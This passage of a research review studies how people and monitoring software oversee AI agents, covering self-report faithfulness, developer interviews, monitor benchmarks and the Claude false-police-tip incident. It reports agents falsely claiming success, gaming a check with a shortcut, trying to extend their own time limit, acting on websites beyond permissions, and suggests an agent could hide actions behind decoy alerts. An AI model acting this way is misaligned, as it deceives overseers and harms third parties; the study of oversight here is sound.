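This means the judge's figure of 35.3 percent unsupported claims can't be used as an estimate. The researchers report it but draw no conclusions from it, and they regard it as a lower bound because the judge mostly erred in the agent's favour. The omission measure also relies partly on the judge's matches, but a lenient judge can only make reports look more complete. The divergence and repair measures depend on extracting plans, which passed a separate hand check with an F1 of 0.81.

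The judge flagged only 26 of the 63 claims that the hand coder found unsupported, so an overseer who relied on it would have seen the other 37 marked as supported. Unsupported claims marked as supported also caused the damage in the 60-step example.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, found a likely reason for such leniency. In simulated customer-service tasks, model judges gave higher completion scores to agents that used confident closing language, whether or not the task had succeeded. Five judges were tested with several prompts, and none scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of true successes from false ones.

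Stronger models with better instructions can catch many more unfaithful claims. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra, a recent OpenAI model, a list of common reporting faults and asked it to compare each claim with the log. It caught 87 percent of the unfaithful claims that human annotators had identified, and 91 percent of its flags were correct. When given only a one-sentence request, the same model caught 60 percent. The two studies used different claims and different standards, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Nobody has yet shown that reviewers make better decisions with the detector's output.

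### What developers catch

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a broader study that counts the problems developers noticed themselves in 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories. SWE-chat supplied 5,785 of the sessions, so the study is not independent of the self-report research. A language model searched the conversations for episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to the agent's work, and a second pass removed those without enough evidence, leaving 16,118. Human reviewers judged 93 percent of a sample of these to be genuine.

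Agents reported their work inaccurately in 22.6 percent of the episodes. Typically, the agent announced success too early, and the developer replied that the feature still didn't work. The share was higher for agents run from the command line (26.7 percent) than for those inside a code editor (20.4 percent). It also grew between February 2025 and April 2026, but the overall rate of episodes fell, so false reports did not necessarily become more common. The growth was not statistically significant within either setting alone.

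In about 90 percent of episodes, developers lost only effort and trust. Few conversations showed a resolution, and in 91 percent of those that did, the developer had to object first. That figure partly reflects the method, because an error that the agent corrected before anyone complained would not normally count as an episode. The data also exclude false reports that developers believed, which is a more serious gap for targeted review.

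Yang and colleagues examined 435 reports, whether or not anyone had complained about them, and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 (37 percent). The Transluce team found severe overselling in 1.8 percent of SWE-chat sessions, counting only cases that were flagrant or had serious consequences. At the rate Yang and colleagues found, an overseer who opened every report with an unfaithful claim would open more than a third of all reports, mostly for faults well below the Transluce team's threshold.

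Tang and colleagues also found a better signal than departure from the plan. After a session with at least one episode, the next session in the same repository had one 52 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent after a session without any. An overseer could check more closely after a bad session without needing a provenance graph. Difficult projects, or developers who complain more than others, may explain part of the pattern. Developers may also pay closer attention after a failure, as participants in the Python experiment seemed to do, and so notice more problems in the next session even if the agent does no worse.

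## Interviews and incident reports on how overseers choose what to check

Session logs show that developers caught a problem but not why they opened one file and skipped another. To find out, Dhanorkar and Passi interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025, asking what they did before, during and after an agent's run. All used agents at work at least weekly, and 12 used them daily.

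The interviewees talked most about checking the work after the agent had finished, by reading the changed code, running tests or asking another language model to judge it. Few watched the agent while it worked, and most never looked at its reasoning unprompted. Those who did open the log or the reasoning usually skimmed it, and one was satisfied when the agent "did the right thing based on what it said". The researchers suspect that people watched so little because they had already split their work into small tasks that agents finished quickly. People overseeing day-long runs, where process provenance is most needed, may behave differently.

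### What prompts a closer look

How closely developers read the code depended largely on what it was for. One who worked on part of a larger system approved every line, because colleagues made decisions that relied on the developer knowing exactly how the code worked. Another, who built prototypes for demonstrations, was happy to let the agent "run wild". In the simple model, they were allocating their time by *L*, the loss that catching an error would prevent, and they didn't need a record of the agent's run to do so.

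They had only rough cues to *p*, the probability of an error. Some of them suspected that the agent had lost track of the task when a run was unusually long or a conversation had many turns. One had noticed that after 30 minutes to an hour an agent would start doing things nobody had asked for. They used failed tests to decide which code to read first. Software could easily display run times and turn counts beside each result, though someone would first have to measure how well these numbers predict errors. None of these cues would have led an overseer to the January baseline in the bus example, which the agent chose in one ordinary step.

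Developers also took shortcuts. Several assumed the agent had followed its plan, although agents in the SWE-chat sessions often skipped planned steps. Others took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and participants in the Python experiment missed most silent defects in code that passed. One interviewee thought that with good enough tests nobody would need to read the code, but added that people would then have to take full responsibility for the tests.

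Spot checks were common too. One developer looked over the name and inputs of every function before saving the code, and asked the agent whether any that looked odd were necessary. For large changes, another had the agent draw a diagram of how data moved through the code. This is a quick way to see whether the main parts connect, but the diagram is still the agent's self-report.

Developers tended to trust agents most in the areas they knew least about. One read every line of a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, decided that the code "looked legit", and released the feature. Another gave the same prompt to two agents and felt safer when the answers agreed.

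By the formula, one person can reasonably save time by trusting the agent's code in an unfamiliar language. A reviewer who doesn't know Go has a low *d*, the chance of recognising an error, so an hour of reading prevents little loss. But the errors remain, so it makes sense to give that code to someone who knows Go. A record could help by showing which kind of reviewer each part of a result needs.

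Developers had two complaints about *c*, the time a check takes. They found an agent's code slower to read than their own, and one spent quite a while working out how to change something as small as a font size. They also felt obliged to review everything again after an agent fixed a problem, in case it had altered something else. Ordinary comparison tools already show which lines a fix changed. Check links could also show which earlier tests and reviews still apply, so the reviewer could repeat only the others.

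The 17 developers were experienced and worked at well-resourced companies, 12 of them at the same firm as the researchers. Agents have also improved a great deal since mid-2025. The interviews are good evidence of the habits a provenance display would have to fit into, but they don't measure how often a record helps, because nobody counted the errors these developers caught or missed.

### Attention during a run

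In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) observed engineers at work instead of relying on their recollections. Four engineers at a large software company in the Philippines, whose experience ranged from less than one year to more than ten, each did one task with the coding agent Cline. The agent had to write a script that found the Excel file containing a "dashboard" sheet and copied data into a new workbook. The researchers supplied the prompt and set no time limit.

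All four engineers concentrated during planning. Three checked the files in the folder first and read the agent's plan carefully. Once Cline started writing and running code, it produced a lot of text, and two engineers looked around the room until it had results or a question for them. Another made the remark that gave the paper its title. At the end, the engineers mostly checked whether the new Excel file was right. Only one looked further, after noticing inconsistencies in the output.

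The researchers then hid the code and asked the engineers about it. None could say how many functions the script had, and only two understood what the first function did.

This is weak evidence that inattention causes missed errors. Only four people took part, a researcher was in the room, and the task had no planted fault to miss. An engineer can also check a script properly and then forget how many functions it has. Looking away while a program runs may be efficient if the person later returns to the steps that matter. However, two of the engineers moved on quickly while the screen still showed plenty of new output.

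The pattern matches the interviews. In both studies, people paid much more attention to the plan and the finished output than to the steps in between.

### A right answer from one fly

Scientists have a particular reason to check the intermediate steps of a run, because a result is of little use to them if the method was unsound. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. Passi also co-wrote the interview study, so the two works share a point of view. The laboratory's biologists and computer scientists test agents, including Claude Code and Codex, on ordinary research tasks. They set repeatable tasks and examine the outputs, traces and logs afterwards, rather than watching each run.

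In one task, an agent had to use video of fruit flies to compare how fast they moved with a light on and off. It was supposed to average the values for each fly and then average across the group. Instead, it used one fly with plenty of tracking data to represent all the others. That fly's speed happened to be close to the average, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The team discovered the shortcut only when it reviewed how the agent had reached the answer.

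The case strongly supports recording the process, because even comparing the answer with the correct one did not reveal the fault. The same shortcut could give a badly wrong result on another group of flies. A provenance graph might have exposed the shortcut quickly by tracing the group average to a single fly, but the reader would still have to know that the laboratory averages across all the flies in a group.

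A graph would be less useful for catching another fault the team described. In this task, the agent labels each moment of a fly's walk according to whether a leg is on the ground or swinging. Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between them without adjusting for this can shift every label by one video frame. The code runs without errors and the plot still looks plausible. The provenance graph would probably look normal, because the right files would feed the right steps. The two faults fit the explanation suggested by the Magentic-UI studies, that seeing the process helps people notice missing steps more than steps done wrongly. But they are only two examples, and Passi and Singh chose them because they were instructive.

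The laboratory's lead researcher quickly checks for larger mistakes by plotting the positions of a walking fly's left and right front legs over a couple of seconds. The fly alternates these legs, so the two lines should rise and fall in opposite phase. If they don't, something earlier in the analysis is wrong. The plot tests many steps at once, although it would miss a shift of one frame.

### Whether a person in the loop is enough

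Passi and Singh draw on cases like these to argue against the common assumption that an agent is safe if a person supervises it. They divide supervision into steering before the run, monitoring during it and auditing afterward, and find a problem with each.

Auditors often have too much to read. In an example Passi and Singh take from another study, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a question about the birthplaces of US presidents, leaving a log of 7,230 words. People who monitor a run have the same problem and less time, because the agent keeps acting while they read. People who steer an agent set limits and give guidance, so they need to foresee what might go wrong. The agent also has to stay within those limits. When experiments by Sakana AI's "AI Scientist" ran too long, the system tried to extend its time limit instead of making the experiments faster.

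Passi and Singh conclude that people can intervene usefully only if they understand the agent's weaknesses, can see what it is doing and have real control over it. Companies often provide a stop button or an approval prompt instead, which is easier to build than a usable account of the work. The person supervising may then be blamed for a failure they had no realistic chance of preventing. Passi and Singh want the companies that build agents to share responsibility with the organisations that deploy them, since the builders determine what people can inspect and the deploying organisations determine whether overseers have enough time, training and authority.

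The best reply to this evidence is that much of it concerns people working with poor records. Someone who struggles to audit a raw log of 7,230 words might do better with a well-designed one. Better displays have already saved people time, as with VibeTrace's graph and, less clearly, the redesigned trace in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. Halving the time each check takes would let one overseer do twice as many. Passi and Singh partly agree, since they ask builders for "actionable, not exhaustive" transparency and for records that connect results to the work behind them.

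The reply is convincing about what overseers can see but less so about what they can recognise, because the redesigned trace did not help people catch more errors. It also does not address the organisational problem. An analyst who learns from the record that the baseline is wrong still needs the authority to hold back the report, and someone must be assigned to read the record.

### A false tip to the police

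A company can have a complete transcript of a harmful action and not know about the action for months. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which its Claude models acted on real websites in ways nobody had intended. In some, a model obtained access or data it should not have had. In another, a model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide.

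Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) recounts the case. Claude Haiku 4.5's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. One page about a homicide had a tip form. The model submitted the form, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data and making purchases, but not submitting forms. Whoever wrote the instructions did not foresee this case, which is the weakness of steering that Passi and Singh describe.

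The model submitted the tip on 18 July. Anthropic found out 72 days later, on 28 September, according to TechCrunch as relayed by Bot Mutiny. Anthropic told the police on 7 or 8 October, depending on the account. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

Anthropic kept transcripts of its models' runs, and the police website kept the tip, with its date and time. The police record was independent, because neither the model nor Anthropic controlled it. But the tip was marked as spam in the website's records, and nobody forwarded it. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police knew nothing about the tip until Anthropic contacted them, and then they found the entry. The independent record helped confirm what had happened, but it did not alert anyone, because the tip looked like an anonymous message from a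 member of the public.

The order in which Anthropic searched its transcripts probably accounts for much of the delay. According to the company's account in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026), most of the cases came to light in a review that began in July. Staff started with cybersecurity tests, in which models should have had no internet access, and later added runs in which models could have reached the internet, including those where access was intentional. They looked first for incidents as serious as the break-ins the company had already reported, then for milder ones. They would have found a false tip from a run with intentional access late, because it was a milder incident and came from a type of run added later.

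This was targeted review on a very large scale, and putting the most serious cases first was reasonable. But the ranking depended on the company's own judgment of what was serious. Anthropic described the impact as minimal, while the police pointed to the "real victims, grieving families and investigators" involved in unsolved cases. An overseer who estimates *L* only from the operator's point of view may review harms to other people last.

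The review also missed some transcripts. The first scan covered about 141,000 but overlooked a set of runs that had internet access, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Staff noticed these runs in August while preparing material for METR, an independent evaluator, and found a fourth break-in among them, from January. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Staff could have found the missing runs sooner with a searchable record of each run's actual network connections than with a list of intended settings.

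Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that matched, just under 2 percent, more closely. Reading those at one minute each would take a person about 77 years of full-time work. The wider search found no further incidents as serious as the four break-ins, but a search for break-ins could easily miss a false tip.

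All of this evidence comes from a company investigating its own products. Rijo points out that the October report omits the number of incidents and the number of transcripts reviewed, so nobody can calculate how often such actions occurred or what share of them the review caught. In this incident, detection failed because the record sat unread, but one incident is not enough to estimate how often reading records earlier would prevent harm.

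Anthropic has switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Bot Mutiny reports that the company's new software blocked every case described in the report when the company tested it. But the developers already knew about those cases, and a harder test would use incidents they had not seen.

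## Benchmarks of software that picks out steps for review

Anthropic could search 481 million transcripts only because software chose which ones to read closely. A monitor works the same way in everyday oversight. It reads the whole record of a run and gives the overseer a short list to check. For the bus analysis, a useful entry might be: "The agent compared April with January, which produced the 8 percent. Should it have used April of last year?" It would also link to the line of the script that mentions January.

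The monitor may leave an error off the list, or the overseer may read the entry and see nothing wrong. If the monitor lists half of the errors and the overseer recognises 65 percent of those, together they catch about a third of all errors. Needless entries also take up the overseer's time. Most benchmarks published so far test the monitor alone, which does not require recruiting reviewers.

### What AgentMonBench tests

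*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentMonBench, which tests monitors on software projects. The benchmark has three parts with 100 examples each.

| Part | What the monitor receives | What it has to find |
|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | A project's code, and a task document with a few requirements deleted | Behaviour in the code that the document no longer specifies (484 deleted requirements) |
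| SilentSwap | A complete task document, and code with five altered behaviours | The alterations (500 in all) |
| FeedbackTrace | The trace of a real session, up to the moment before the user objected | The decision the user objected to (one per session) |

SpecGAP imitates a common situation in which an agent has incomplete instructions and fills the gaps itself. For example, the instructions for testing AI models might omit the rule for scoring unanswered questions, and the choice of rule can reverse the models' ranking.

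In SilentSwap, an AI model made small changes that contradict the document, such as accepting answers with a similar meaning where the document requires an exact match. Each change had to leave the project's existing tests passing. A special test, hidden from the monitor, had to fail whenever the change was present and pass whenever it was absent, even with the other four changes in place. An overseer who relied on check links to the existing tests would therefore miss all 500 changes.

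FeedbackTrace uses Python sessions from SWE-chat. The monitor must describe the decision, its effect and what the user should confirm, and cite one or two messages or tool calls as evidence. In an illustrative case, an agent deletes saved data that the user wanted to keep while tidying up.

AI models drafted most of the reference answers, and people then reviewed them. A second reviewer agreed with the first on 92 to 94 percent of the items in each part. Reviewers changed the FeedbackTrace drafts the most, keeping the model's choice of evidence in only 64 of the 100 sessions.

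FeedbackTrace is the most relevant of the three parts to process provenance because it is the only one where the monitor reads a trace instead of finished code. But it covers only decisions that users noticed and disliked, and a monitor would be most valuable for the ones they overlooked. Sun and colleagues also kept only sessions with a single such decision and told the monitor that there was one to find, which an overseer wouldn't know about a new trace.

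### The behaviour graph

Sun and colleagues also propose a way to prepare the material for a monitor, called the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph. For a trace, it works like this:

1. A program cuts the trace into units of evidence. Each paragraph of the agent's messages is one unit, and so is each tool call together with its result. Every unit keeps its original text and position.
2. The program groups units into behaviours, each made up of a demand from the user, the agent's actions and its response. It relies on explicit clues such as call identifiers and replies.
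3. It groups behaviours that belong to the same task, and links tasks that follow or refer to one another.
4. The monitor receives the result task by task, with the latest task labelled "current" and the others "history".

For code, a behaviour consists of a condition, an operation and a result. The program groups behaviours by function and links functions that call or pass data to each other. It also ranks the project's files by how well they match the task document. The monitor picks files from this ranking, and the program returns the relevant functions, the functions directly linked to them and the matching passages of the document.

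No language model helps build the graph, so it avoids the invented links that are possible in LEDGER, where a second agent draws the edges. But it also has no equivalent of LEDGER's `supports` and `checked_by` edges. In the bus example, the graph would put the office's question, the script and the 8 percent figure side by side, and the monitor would still have to detect that January was a poor choice.

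### Better at finding than at understanding

Eight models served as monitors, once with the graph and once with the raw material. In the raw version, they could search and open code files or read a session's full history in order. Nine scores for each model gave 72 comparisons. The models did better with the graph in 67, tied in one and did worse in four.

| Score (0 to 1) | Mean of eight models, raw | Mean of eight models, graph | GPT-5.6 Sol, raw | GPT-5.6 Sol, graph |
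|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP: missing requirements identified | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.456 | 0.505 |
| SilentSwap: altered code located | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.464 | 0.671 |
| SilentSwap: alterations described correctly | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.598 | 0.598 |
| FeedbackTrace: evidence found | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.550 | 0.610 |
| FeedbackTrace: decision identified | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.480 | 0.493 |

The location score measures how much the lines the monitor names overlap with the altered lines, and naming the wrong file or function scores 0. "Evidence found" is the share of sessions in which the monitor cited at least one of the right messages or tool calls. For "decision identified", also called the verification-point score, two AI judges compare the monitor's description with the reference and award 1, 0.5 or 0.

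With the graph, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol located altered code much more accurately but described the alterations no better. On FeedbackTrace, its score for identifying decisions rose from 0.480 to 0.493, equivalent to getting about one more session right out of 100. Sun and colleagues give no margins of error, and a gain that small could easily be due to chance.

The four losses are small too. GPT-5.6 Terra did slightly worse with the graph on two of the three FeedbackTrace scores, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did slightly worse at identifying missing requirements and asking about them. The results also depend on the judge. On a stricter score for locating altered code, three of the models did worse with the graph according to one judge and better according to the other.

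The SilentSwap result depends partly on matching files and passages to the task document. Removing that matching while keeping the rest of the graph lowered location scores by 0.15 to 0.21 for the three models tested, and all three then scored lower than with the raw code. An adapted version of RepoGraph, an older method that links code by definitions and calls, also did worse than raw code in 41 of 48 comparisons. A graph seems to help a monitor when it connects the work to what the user asked for. Designers of provenance displays could therefore include the user's requirements, since a list of `used` and `wasGeneratedBy` relations doesn't contain them.

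The graph looks more useful for long sessions, where overseers need help most. With raw traces, the three models in this comparison found evidence in an average of 67 percent of the shortest third of sessions and 42 percent of the longest third. The graph raised the average for the longest third by about 11 percentage points. For short sessions it made little difference, and one model did worse with it.

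In most of the remaining failures, the monitor could see the relevant evidence. By one judge's scores, 55 to 59 of the 100 FeedbackTrace sessions were failures, depending on the model, and the monitor had the relevant messages in all of them. In the two code parts, the relevant lines were in view in about 70 to 80 percent of failures. People in the Magentic-UI studies also often missed errors that their display plainly showed.

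Sun and colleagues ran all eight models with reasoning switched off or set low, so the scores probably understate what a monitor could do today. It is less clear whether the graph would help a stronger monitor as much.

### False alarms

The main test contains only sessions with something to find, so it cannot show whether a monitor also flags sessions that don't need review. A monitor that flags every session would never miss a bad one, but it would be useless. Sun and colleagues therefore ran a second test, in which three models had to distinguish examples that called for the user's attention from examples that did not. Each part of the test had 50 examples of each kind.

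On FeedbackTrace, GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 88 percent of the harmless sessions with the raw trace and 84 percent with the graph. GLM-5.3's rate fell much more, from 36 percent to 16 percent.

Those percentages come from a test in which half of the sessions needed attention. Suppose instead that only 10 sessions in 100 need attention, and the overseer has time to check 20, chosen at random from the flagged ones.

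| Monitor | Flagged, of sessions that needed it | Flagged, of sessions that didn't | Total flagged per 100 | Sessions needing attention among the 20 checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random choice) | – | – | – | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, raw | 90% | 88% | 88 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, graph | 94% | 84% | 85 | 2.2 |
| Kimi K3, raw | 50% | 40% | 41 | 2.4 |
| Kimi K3, graph | 58% | 30% | 33 | 3.5 |
| GLM-5.3, raw | 46% | 36% | 37 | 2.5 |
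| GLM-5.3, graph | 54% | 16% | 20 | 5.4 |

*The two columns of percentages are from Sun and colleagues' test. The last two columns are illustrative.*

Luna detects the most problems but is the worst of the three monitors, because the sessions it flags are hardly better than a random sample. GLM-5.3 with the graph misses almost half of the sessions that need attention, but an overseer who follows its flags still finds more than twice as many as by chance. The graph raised detection in all nine comparisons across the benchmark's three parts and reduced false alarms in eight. For targeted review, this is the paper's best result and matters more than the main scores.

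The test used only 50 sessions of each kind, so GLM-5.3's improvement is a drop from 18 false alarms to 8. The test also scored only the yes-or-no answer, so a monitor that flagged the right session for the wrong reason got full credit. An overseer who followed that monitor's explanation might spend time reviewing a harmless step.

### Replaying a run with one action changed

AgentMonBench scores a monitor on whether it names the same decision as the annotators, but a match does not show that the decision affected the outcome. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tests a diagnosis by changing the blamed step and rerunning the rest. Wang and colleagues had pointed out in their survey that only a rerun can settle whether a later step depended on something earlier.

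The runs take place in a simulated back office for an online retailer, where agents issue refunds, cancel orders, send emails and correct stock records. A program compares the final state of the system with the right outcome, down to the cent. Canale and Soulis collected 62 runs in which small models failed and kept failing when they retried the task. Another model, the diagnoser, reads each failed run, chooses one step and supplies a replacement action. The software restores the simulation to the moment before that step, carries out the replacement and lets the original agent continue without further help. The software repeats this five times because the agent's later choices vary.

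An agent that gets a second try may succeed by luck. The software therefore also replays the same step five times with the original action, as a placebo, and subtracts:

causal repair = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action

This correction is large. When the researchers replayed random steps and changed nothing, the agent succeeded 27.7 percent of the time.

In one run, the agent calculated refunds for late deliveries and sent the customer an incomplete email. Nine diagnosers rewrote the email, at step 43. With seven of the rewrites, all five continuations succeeded, compared with one in five under the placebo, for a repair of 80 points. With the other two, four of the five succeeded. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead blamed the refund at step 42 and raised it from €2.66 to €12.26. No continuation succeeded with that change, compared with three in five under the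 placebo, for a repair of −60 points. An overseer who acted on that diagnosis would have made the outcome worse.

The best of the 13 diagnosers, xAI's Grok 4.7, averaged 51.3 points (95 percent interval 40 to 63). After correction for multiple comparisons, no two models differed significantly, and no model repaired any of the same five failures. Canale and Soulis also scored each model by how often it chose the step that the other models chose most often. GPT-6 Astra ranked first on that measure but eighth in actual repairs. The rankings are too uncertain to reveal much about GPT-6 Astra itself, but the gap suggests that agreement about where a run went wrong is an unreliable proxy for a correction that works. Benchmarks that score against annotators' labels, including AgentMonBench, depend on that kind of agreement.

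A successful repair doesn't have to fix the original cause. If an agent fails to read the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40, either making it read the policy or correcting the payment could correct the outcome. Either repair is fine for an overseer who needs today's refund to be right, but a developer who wants to prevent the next wrong refund needs to know about step 5.

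Few overseers could use this method in its current form, because it requires a system that software can restore exactly and a program that can check whether the outcome is right. The transport office could rerun the bus analysis with a different baseline and see the 8 percent figure change. That would show that the choice of January affected the result, but no program could determine which baseline was right.

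### Diagnosing afterwards and intervening live

The diagnosers had an advantage because they knew the run had failed. In a second test, a supervisor model followed each run as it unfolded and could replace one action just before the agent did something irreversible, such as issuing a refund. Canale and Soulis mixed the 62 failing runs with 25 that were going to succeed and did not tell the supervisor which were which.

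| Model | Repair afterwards (points) | Repair live (points) | False alarms in 25 good runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 45.2 | 30.6 | 3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 37.1 | 32.9 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 47.1 | 45.5 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32.3 | 35.5 | 1 |

*Both repair columns cover the same 62 failing runs.*

Only GPT-6.1 Sol's drop is statistically significant. Its interventions tended to come early, and 81 percent of them made the agent read something, compared with 41 to 48 percent for the other supervisors. The agent could then read the document and still make the same mistake. When Sol diagnosed a run afterwards, it usually corrected the mistake where it occurred. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small model that took only the live test, repaired 43.5 points with three false alarms. Anyone choosing a monitor should test it in the role it will have, since skill at explaining failures may not carry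 over to live supervision.

The supervisors told good runs from bad ones much better than the monitors did on FeedbackTrace. They stepped in on at least 59 of the 62 failing runs and on no more than 8 of the 25 good ones. Most of the good runs came from a stronger agent that produced none of the failures, so the supervisors might simply have recognised its style. The researchers checked this with extra successful runs from the weaker agents and found fewer false alarms on those. The difference from FeedbackTrace more likely arises because refund policies are written down, whereas a user's objection in a coding session often depends on a preference that isn't in the trace.

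False alarms also did little harm in the simulation, because the agent usually completed the task anyway. Canale and Soulis set a penalty of 5 points for each interruption, but that figure is a guess, and an overseer who has to drop other work to answer might set it much higher. Other reasons for caution are that all 62 failures come from one simulated business and that a single small model produced 41 of them.

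### Whether the agent used the evidence it cites

A list entry is easier to check if each claim in the agent's report comes with its evidence. In *TRACER*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) trained a model to provide such evidence when it answers questions about images. As the model writes each sentence, it records which tool result supports the sentence and marks the sentence as a quotation, a compression (a faithful summary) or an inference.

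Another model wrote answers and citations for existing tool runs to create the training examples. Yu and colleagues then removed each cited piece of evidence and discarded the example if neither the answer nor its citations changed. This test, along with checks on format, correct answers and the logic of each citation, cut 23,655 candidates to 14,183. Yu and colleagues don't say how many failed the removal test alone.

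The test can err in both directions. If two tool results contain the same fact, the answer stays the same when either one is removed, even if the agent relied on both. If the answer does change, the verifier needed the evidence, but this does not prove that the agent used it. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this, and describe their records as an external structure that others can verify, not an account of the model's internal workings.

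The trained model answered 78.2 percent of the test questions correctly, compared with 70.9 percent for the same base model trained to use tools without citations. It also made 30 percent fewer tool calls. An AI judge found that all the citations were genuine and reasonable in 93.6 percent of the model's answers. But the judge checked only whether each cited result existed and supported the sentence, so this figure does not show what influenced the answers. Yu and colleagues used the removal test to choose examples but do not report it for the trained model's own answers.

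An overseer could easily overlook that difference. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, a model called a text-recognition tool but never cited its output, and they treat the call as redundant, which is probably right in that case. By the same reasoning, the newspaper article in the bus run would be redundant because no sentence in the report needs it as support, though it led the agent to January. TRACER's training also rewards the model for citing a larger share of its tool calls. This discourages unnecessary calls, but a model might also learn to avoid consulting anything it doesn't intend to mention, or to add a sentence citing each source it opened.

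### Security alerts

Security teams had the same shortage of review time long before AI agents. Their software raises an alert when a program does something suspicious, and most alerts are false. *NODOZE* (Hassan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) used provenance graphs to rank these alerts.

A single event often looks the same whether or not it belongs to an attack. Ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files for extortion, reads and writes many files in a short time, and so does an ordinary ZIP program. Earlier events can distinguish the two, since the ransomware may have arrived as an email attachment. NoDoze traces the chain of events before and after each alert. It scores each event's rarity by comparing how often that exact event has happened on the company's computers with how often the same program has taken that kind of action on any target. It then combines the scores along the chain. If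 a print service starts a program that rewrites files, and that has never happened in the company before, NoDoze ranks the alert higher.

Hassan and colleagues tested NoDoze on 191 computers at NEC Labs America over five days, during which they simulated 50 attacks. The existing software raised 364 alerts, 50 true and 314 false. With the cut-off set just low enough to keep every true alert, NoDoze removed 84 percent of the false ones. An analyst would have been left with about 100 alerts, half of them real. NoDoze also shortened what the analyst had to read, for example by reducing the graph of one simulated ransomware attack from 5,948 items to 19.

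Hassan and colleagues calculated the paper's best-known figure, a saving of about 90 hours of analysts' time a week, by assuming that a false alert takes 20 minutes to investigate. They did not time any analysts. They also set the cut-off knowing which alerts were true, information a company would not have.

NoDoze did much worse in a later test on a different public dataset, reported in *Carbon Filter* (Oliver, Batta and colleagues, 2024). The test measured the chance that a method ranks a random true alert above a random false one, where 0.5 is guessing. NoDoze scored 0.60, compared with 0.95 in its own paper. Most of the researchers worked for Broadcom, which sells a rival filter, but one had helped to create NoDoze. Another provenance method, RapSheet, scored 0.90 on the same data, so NoDoze's poor result seems to be due more to how it scores events than to provenance in general. Broadcom's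 filter scored 0.94 without tracing any history. It groups alerts by the command that started the program, and is also designed to check other features of each alert for anything unusual.

NoDoze also took about 10 seconds per alert. Some of Broadcom's customers get tens of millions of alerts a day, and at that speed one machine would need more than three years to process ten million. Oliver and colleagues partly solved this by discarding most alerts with their fast filter and then tracing the history of the rest.

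Speed matters far less for agents, because the software could spend 10 seconds on each step of a run with a few hundred steps and still finish within the hour. NoDoze's scoring is harder to apply to agents because it relies on rarity, and an agent's mistakes are often ordinary. Comparing April with January is a common kind of choice, so a rarity score would probably put it near the bottom of the list. Attacks are also easier to label than agent errors, since a security team can usually determine whether an alert was an attack, while users disagree about what counts as a mistake.

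The resemblance is closer when an agent does something nobody expected, as in the Claude incidents, where models acted on outside websites. Rarity scores are designed to catch events like a first-ever connection to a police tip form, at least in a set of runs where agents don't normally submit forms. In one scenario from Hassan and colleagues' security research, a thief sets off harmless alerts to keep the analysts busy. An agent trying to hide something could use the same tactic.

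### What a reviewer would do with the list

None of these five works measured whether people make better decisions when they have the monitor's list. Sun and colleagues scored the list against reference answers, and Canale and Soulis let software apply the model's correction without human approval. Yu and colleagues measured citations, and the security papers counted alerts.

The closest work is by Sun and colleagues, who gave Codex five research tasks. Codex did each task once as usual and once with a review procedure that prompted it to examine its own work using the graph. In one task, a new model seemed to beat the baseline, with 90 correct answers out of 120 compared with 86. The review showed that 8 of the new model's 80 extra training examples were altered copies of the questions used for scoring, so Codex kept the baseline. In another task, the review showed that four connection checks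 had passed on a stored response, so Codex withdrew its claim that the live service worked.

The other three cases changed less. In one, Codex corrected a flaw in the randomisation and reached the same conclusion. In another, it added a caveat to a comparison of two training methods. In the third, it asked the user whether accuracy or another measure mattered more, and the user chose accuracy, which the agent had picked on its own in the ordinary run. With one run each way, these cases can't separate the effect of the graph from that of the added instructions to stop and check. The agent also reviewed its own work, so the check was not independent.

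A list that scores well might help a reviewer less than its scores suggest. In the experiments with agent traces, neat presentation sometimes made people more confident in wrong answers, and a short list could likewise make them too confident about the steps it leaves out. Even the best monitor in the false-alarm table would have failed to flag 46 percent of the sessions that needed attention. An overseer who treated unflagged sessions as approved would miss those, including any they would have caught by skimming the trace. People may also stop reading a list full of false alarms. Hassan and colleagues mention the theft of 40 million card records from the retailer Target in 2013, when staff mistook real alerts for the usual false ones.

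A trial could settle much of this by comparing overseers given a monitor's list of steps with overseers given a random selection of steps or only the trace. It would need runs without errors and runs with known errors, including some that the monitor missed.

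## Tampering and missing entries: tests and proofs

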